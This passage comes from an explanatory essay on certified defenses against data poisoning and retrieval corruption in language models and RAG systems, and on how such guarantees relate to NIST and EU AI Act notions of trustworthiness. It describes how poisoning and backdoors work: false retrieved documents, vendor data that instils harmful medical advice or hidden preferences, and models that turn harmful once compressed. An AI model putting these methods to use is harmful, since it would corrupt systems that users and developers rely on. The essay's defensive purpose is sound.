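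*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced RobustRAG, a method that has the model answer separately from each small group of documents and then combines the answers. One false document can affect only one answer. Free-text answers are hard to combine because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest", so RobustRAG combines keywords or next-token probabilities. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) object that this loses information, so the system does worse when nobody is attacking it and struggles with long answers.

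More recent systems try to remove the false documents and then let the model answer normally. Shen and colleagues also get a separate answer from each document, but they use a second model to detect contradictions and keep the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. They break ties in favor of the set with higher-ranked search results. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how each document changes the internal state of a separate language model and discards documents whose effect is unlike that of the majority. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) turns every small subset of the documents into an embedding, finds the tightest cluster containing more than half of the subsets, and combines the documents in the subset at the cluster's center.

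| Method | What the theorem guarantees | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* | A limit on the effect on the answer | Few groups contain a false document |
| Shen and colleagues | Probably no false document among those kept | At most a fifth are false, and the contradiction detector rarely errs |
| Quan and colleagues | No false document among those kept | Fewer than half are false, and all of them look different to the separate model |
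| Tan and colleagues | A limit on how far the combined embedding moves | More than half of the subsets contain no false document |

The conditions can be hard to meet. If four of 20 documents are false, the theorem by Shen and colleagues requires the detector to report a false contradiction between two honest answers less than about 3% of the time. Their detector was wrong on about 9% of ordinary test pairs and 30% of deliberately difficult ones. These error rates include other kinds of mistakes, so they aren't directly comparable with the 3% limit, but they give little reason to assume the detector meets it.

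Quan and colleagues assume that false documents are separated from honest ones in the second model's internal state, and this separation is most of what a filter needs. They say it may not hold for every false document. Tan and colleagues' condition depends on the size of the subsets. If two of ten documents are false, 28 of the 45 pairs are clean but only 56 of the 120 triples are, so the condition holds for pairs and fails for triples.

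Only the first theorem in the table covers the model's answer. The others cover only the documents or their embedding, and a model can give a wrong answer even when the documents are unpoisoned. In an experiment on one dataset with 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, Tan and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 1% and an accuracy of 71%. The bound on the embedding does not imply these figures.

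### Learning what several sources agree on

A developer may buy fine-tuning data from several vendors. If one is dishonest, all its examples could be false, which may be far more than a certificate for individual examples can tolerate. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) therefore treat each vendor's dataset as a unit. They fine-tune one "teacher" model on each dataset, have the teachers jointly write new answers to the training prompts, and train a fresh model on those answers.

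The simplest version gives each possible next token the lowest probability that any teacher gives it, then rescales the probabilities to total 100%. Suppose one teacher gives an advertisement a probability of 80% and ordinary advice 20%, while the other gives them 1% and 99%. The minimums are 1% and 20%, so after rescaling the advertisement has a probability of about 5%, compared with about 40% if the teachers were averaged.

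The paper's lemma shows that a simpler method, training a model to stay close to all the teachers under the usual measure of distance between distributions, amounts to averaging them. This method fails because a behavior that only one teacher learned can partly survive the averaging. The lemma supports using the minimum instead, but it gives no upper bound on how often the final model misbehaves.

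The evidence for the method itself is experimental. In one test, four teachers learned to classify users' requests, and between one and three of them also learned to give bad medical advice. A version of the method that keeps only the changes all the teachers agree on produced a model that gave bad advice in 2 to 4 of 80 answers. It classified about 87% of requests correctly, compared with 66% before fine-tuning. The method also nearly eliminated a preference for certain animals that teachers had picked up from number sequences in which a person would have found nothing suspicious.

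The method assumes that more sources teach the useful skill than teach any one harmful behavior. Requiring only three of four teachers to agree preserves skills that one vendor's data lacks, but it is riskier. When three of the four had learned bad medical advice, the combined teachers gave it in 36 of 80 answers. One attacker posing as several vendors could exploit this. Narang and colleagues have not tested the method against attackers who know the rule, and the teachers in the medical test were not trained on independently collected datasets.

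### What nobody has certified at full scale

No method published by early December 2026 appears to certify a full-scale language model against poisoning of its pretraining data, even if only 250 documents are poisoned. The largest model for which Ghitu and Wicker computed certificates has 4 billion parameters, and those certificates cover only the preference data. There is also no certificate for the meaning of a long answer, or for an agent that makes a series of decisions, each depending on the results of the last.

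Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, limiting what the agent can access and asking a person to confirm risky actions. These measures can limit the damage from a backdoor that the developer has failed to find, but they don't prove that the model has none.

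## Whether a robustness proof makes a system trustworthy

A robustness guarantee covers one way in which a system can fail. Official definitions of trustworthy AI are much broader.

### What official frameworks require

In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary framework for managing AI risk, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

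- validity and reliability: it does its intended job and keeps doing it
- safety: it does not endanger people, property or the environment
- security and resilience: it withstands attacks and copes with unexpected events
- accountability and transparency: someone answers for it, and people can get information about it
- explainability and interpretability: people can understand how it works and what its outputs mean
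- privacy: it limits intrusion and observation
- fairness: its developers and users keep harmful bias under control

Robustness guarantees mainly concern two of NIST's characteristics of trustworthiness. NIST treats robustness to changing circumstances as part of validity and reliability, and data poisoning as a security issue. It describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", so a proof about poisoning can't make up for a serious privacy failure. The chapter does not require proofs. It describes ongoing testing and monitoring as common ways to confirm that a system works as intended, and for safety it adds simulation and the ability to shut the system down. NIST is now revising the framework.

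The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is binding law. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems, such as those used in medical devices or credit decisions, to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and resilient to outsiders who try to change their outputs. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Companies must declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 15 does not mention proofs either.

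Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, match the Act's robustness and cybersecurity requirements to research on machine learning. Distribution shift falls mostly under robustness, and poisoning under cybersecurity. They conclude that the Act allows some remaining risk and does not require a complex model to resist every attack. They also note that the Act regulates whole systems, including sensors, databases and the software that prepares the inputs. A theorem about a model therefore covers only one component of the system.

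These rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards are late. The law presumes that a company complies if it follows an official standard, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. A draft on cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), includes a clause on testing resistance to poisoning, but its introduction states that it "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". A company could offer a poisoning certificate as evidence, but Article 15 does not require one.

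### NIST's view of certified defenses

NIST also publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and defenses against them, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The latest edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) lists certified defenses as one of several protections against backdoors, along with cleaning the training data, reconstructing the trigger and inspecting the finished model. Its examples of certified defenses include the split-and-vote methods of Levine and Feizi and of Wang and colleagues.

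They call the results on certified defenses encouraging but want methods that work under more general assumptions about the data and for more complex models. They single out large language models as a challenge.

Proofs are attractive because researchers have repeatedly broken defenses supported only by experiments. One study bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another bypassed 13 defenses. A valid proof rules out success for every attack it covers, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

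Cost is a major obstacle to formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification. Engineers in avionics and cryptography have long used it, but Vassilev and colleagues observe that they now do so mainly where regulations require it. If AI companies behave the same way, few will pay for proofs voluntarily.

### From a proof to trust

To get from a robustness theorem to a reason for trusting a system, a hospital needs four premises:

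1. The theorem is correct, and the software does what the theorem describes.
2. The theorem's assumptions hold where the hospital uses the system.
3. The quantity that the theorem limits is the one that matters.
4. The limit is tight enough to act on.

If one of the four premises is false, the system may still work well, but the guarantee is no longer a good reason to think so. A hospital that is 90% sure of each premise should be only about 66% sure that all four are true, if its doubts are independent.

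### Correct theorems and faulty software

Mathematical errors are becoming easier to rule out. In 2026, AI systems made machine-checked proofs far more common. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step, so a theorem that passes follows from its definitions. Checking is useful for long proofs and for proofs written partly by AI, such as the one GPT-6 Astra completed for Klivans and colleagues.

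A checked theorem does not guarantee that a hospital's software satisfies its assumptions. Suppose a hospital splits the records in its registry among 250 models and lets them vote, but first rescales every laboratory value using the average of the whole registry. One false record with an enormous value changes that average, and with it the training data of all 250 models. The software may still report that a prediction can withstand 49 changes, when a single change could reverse it. The theorem is true, but it assumes that each record affects only one model. The hospital could fix this by rescaling with constants chosen in advance.

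Published experiments have a similar gap. The version of Sever that its developers tested, for example, was simpler than the one they analyzed.

Proof checkers can verify software as well as mathematics, but someone has to state what the whole program should do, including how it should prepare the data. Vassilev and colleagues note that the randomness in training makes this harder. An attacker who controls the random choices can also lower a model's accuracy on chosen classes.

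Developers often compress a model after training by storing its weights with fewer digits, and an attacker can design a model that looks harmless until someone compresses it. A hospital that compresses its models should therefore calculate its certificates from the compressed models' votes.

There are also limits to what any verification system can prove. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives one from the fact that individual cases can contain more information than a given formal system can capture. This limit remains even with more computing power, but it does not prevent a hospital from verifying one particular voting program, whose central argument is a few lines of arithmetic.

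### Assumptions that use can break

A hospital often can't check the contamination rate or whether the same rule holds at another hospital. Even if an assumption is true at first, using the system can make it false.

Suppose hospital B sends nurses to visit the patients the model flags. The model flags 100 patients, 80 of whom would have returned without a visit. The visits prevent half of those returns, so 40 patients come back. The model now appears to be wrong about 60 of the 100 instead of 20. If B retrains it on these outcomes, the new model may learn to rate such patients as safe and stop flagging them, so they would no longer get visits.

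Nolte and colleagues discuss feedback loops of this kind as a cause of distribution shift. Article 15 requires companies to address them in systems that keep learning after release.

Attackers can also corrupt more data than a proof assumes. Vassilev and colleagues describe several campaigns in which attackers sent millions of emails to poison Gmail's spam filter. A certificate against a few hundred false examples would have done little to protect the filter.

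Learning theorists have responded by building checks into the learner. One of them, Arsen Vasilyan, co-developed testable learning and TDS learning. In Rasmussen's Aarhus University profile, *Assistant Professor Arsen Vasilyan*, he argues that nobody can know in advance what strategy an attacker will use, so experiments are not enough and "these settings require a good theoretical understanding and formal reliability guarantees". The profile also describes his work on systems that alert users when their assumptions fail. He acknowledges that theory is "still lagging far behind" practice.

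Checks on patients' records would still miss the nurses' effect, which appears only in the outcomes. To measure it, B would have to compare patients who received visits with similar patients who did not, and withholding visits for this purpose may be unethical.

### Ten thousand permitted mistakes

Most of the theorems about error give a bound on the average. A model with an error rate of 1% makes about 10,000 mistakes in a million decisions, and all of them could fall on one group without violating the theorem.

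An attacker may target everyone who shares certain features. Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoning attacks that do this, and cite a proof that there are limits to what any defense against them can achieve.

The obvious remedy is a separate guarantee for each group, but this takes more data. In the simplest case, with a million candidate rules of which one is perfect, about 1,840 records are enough for an error of at most 1% with 99% confidence. To guarantee the same for a group that makes up 1% of patients, the hospital needs about 1,840 records from that group, or about 184,000 in total if it samples patients at random.

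Someone also has to choose the groups. Separate guarantees for women and for patients over 80 do not cover women over 80, who could account for most of the mistakes in both groups. Nolte and colleagues read the Act as calling for accuracy figures overall and for the specific groups on which a system will be used.

Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. An unnecessary phone call does little harm, while missing a patient with heart failure can be fatal. A hospital can count the second mistake as, say, 50 times worse and ask for a limit on the weighted total. Many of the theorems can be adapted to this, but choosing the weight requires medical and ethical judgment.

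### Limits too loose to act on

Many guarantees, such as Levine and Feizi's certificates for added or deleted CIFAR-10 images, are so weak that they may not change any decision.

Whether a proven limit on a model's error rate is too loose depends on the decision the model is used for. Suppose a hospital would use a model to choose whom to phone after discharge if the model erred on less than 20% of patients, but would use it to decide whom to discharge only if it erred on less than 2%. A proven limit of 15% justifies using the model for the phone calls but not for discharges, even if its true error rate is only 1%.

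Protection can also make a system less accurate when nobody attacks it. Suppose an ordinary model is right for 90% of patients, but for only 40% after a successful attack. A voting system is right for 85%, and is guaranteed to be right for at least 70% under the same attack. If the chance of an attack is above one in seven, the voting system is more accurate on average. A hospital that cares most about avoiding disaster might choose the voting system even if an attack is much less likely.

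Accuracy and resistance to attack are in tension, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that optimizing a model for robustness can also make it less fair. They recommend measuring these properties together for every new defense.

### Whether anyone can specify the real world

Some researchers want to extend proofs from a classifier's error to the safety of an AI system's actions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

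A TDS guarantee has roughly the same structure on a small scale. Its world model consists of the assumptions that A's inputs follow a known distribution and that one rule is correct at both hospitals. Its specification is an error of at most ε at B, and its verifier is the learner's test together with the theorem.

Critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model for a system that acts in a real environment. For example, an AI agent that schedules a hospital's operations affects staff, patients and other software. If the world model leaves out something important, a proof about it may be worthless.

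Even supporters of world models set strict requirements for them. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a certifiable system needs a model of the social and mental worlds as well as the physical one. It also argues that this model can't be a neural network, because nobody could then prove that it has the necessary properties. Yu's review *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) adds that accurate predictions don't by themselves make a world model safe, because errors in observation, memory, planning or feedback can still lead to unsafe decisions.

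Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model "need not be a 'complete' model of the world". How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on how people use the system. Where possible, the model should also allow for more than can really happen. TDS learning does this by allowing B's patients to follow any distribution, so nobody has to describe them. But if the model also allowed any labeling rule at B, a useful proof would be impossible without outcomes from B.

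Another reply is that systems could learn their world models, which would reduce the need to specify everything by hand. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes models that are "not only predictive but also formally analyzable", which an agent would keep refining as it acts. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error of a learned, simplified model. But error measured in situations the agent has already met may not match the error in new ones, which is the problem of distribution shift again.

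*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction, but notes that they "remain challenging to construct". The critics' objection is strong for agents with many ways to affect the world, but weaker for a classifier whose guarantee depends on one or two assumptions that doctors can understand and question.

People who rely on testing and monitoring avoid much of this problem because they can observe the system in its real environment. Vassilev and colleagues defend adversarial testing, arguing that it can close off many routes of attack and make the rest too difficult for most attackers. They add that it may not be enough where the stakes are high.

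Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. To establish with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than one case in a million, a tester needs about three million random cases without a failure. Even then, an attacker who knows a secret trigger may be able to make the system fail. Monitoring also has limits because it detects failures only after they happen. If the model predicts whether patients will return within a month, B has to wait a month to learn whether a prediction was right, and it will treat many more patients in the meantime.

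### A guarantee as part of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can combine proofs with tests, monitoring and human review, so no single method has to carry the whole argument. For a readmission model at hospital B, part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
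| Tampering did not change this patient's prediction | A certificate covering 24 altered records, and logs showing that untrusted accounts edited at most 20 | A stolen password, or a step in preparing the data that the certificate ignores |
| The model is accurate enough for B's patients | A TDS test that accepts, and outcomes for a random sample of B's patients | A new discharge policy |
| It is accurate enough for each large group | Separate error rates from B's outcomes | Too few patients in a group |
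| A wrong prediction rarely causes harm | A trial in which doctors reviewed every prediction | Doctors who later stop checking |

The certificate does not show whether anyone could have altered more than 24 records, but the hospital's security staff can investigate that. If a patient's certificate is too small, a doctor can decide without the model.

Other evidence covers what the proof leaves out, such as a change in the labeling rule. It and the proof should also fail for different reasons. If an insider can rewrite both A's registry and the logs, the certificate and the logs together give little more assurance than either does alone.

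A safety case also has to change with the system. A certificate calculated before the hospital retrains its models doesn't apply to the retrained ones, and a sample of last year's patients may not represent this year's. Nolte and colleagues note that under the AI Act, risk management is a continuous process in which companies regularly reassess what level of robustness is appropriate.

### Privacy, accountability and the choice of objective

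A system with a robustness proof can still reveal private information. In a membership inference attack, someone uses a model's answers to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the data came from a study of a rare disease, this could reveal the person's diagnosis. Most provable robustness methods do nothing to protect privacy. Differential privacy is a partial exception, since it limits both such leaks and the effect of poisoned records.

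A robustness certificate also doesn't establish accountability. It can show that 24 altered records would not have changed a patient's prediction, but it doesn't explain the prediction or identify who is responsible for a mistake. NIST connects accountability with transparency because people often need to know how a system reached its output before they can seek a remedy. A vote among 250 models may be harder to explain to a patient than a single simple rule.

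A robustness theorem also cannot show that the hospital chose the right outcome to predict. Suppose a model predicts whether patients will return within a month. A patient who dies at home never returns, so the correct label is "will not return". The training data could have no errors, the training and deployment hospitals could have identical patients, and the model could be right every time. If doctors treated "will not return" as a sign that a patient was safe to send home, they would still discharge some of the patients who most needed care.
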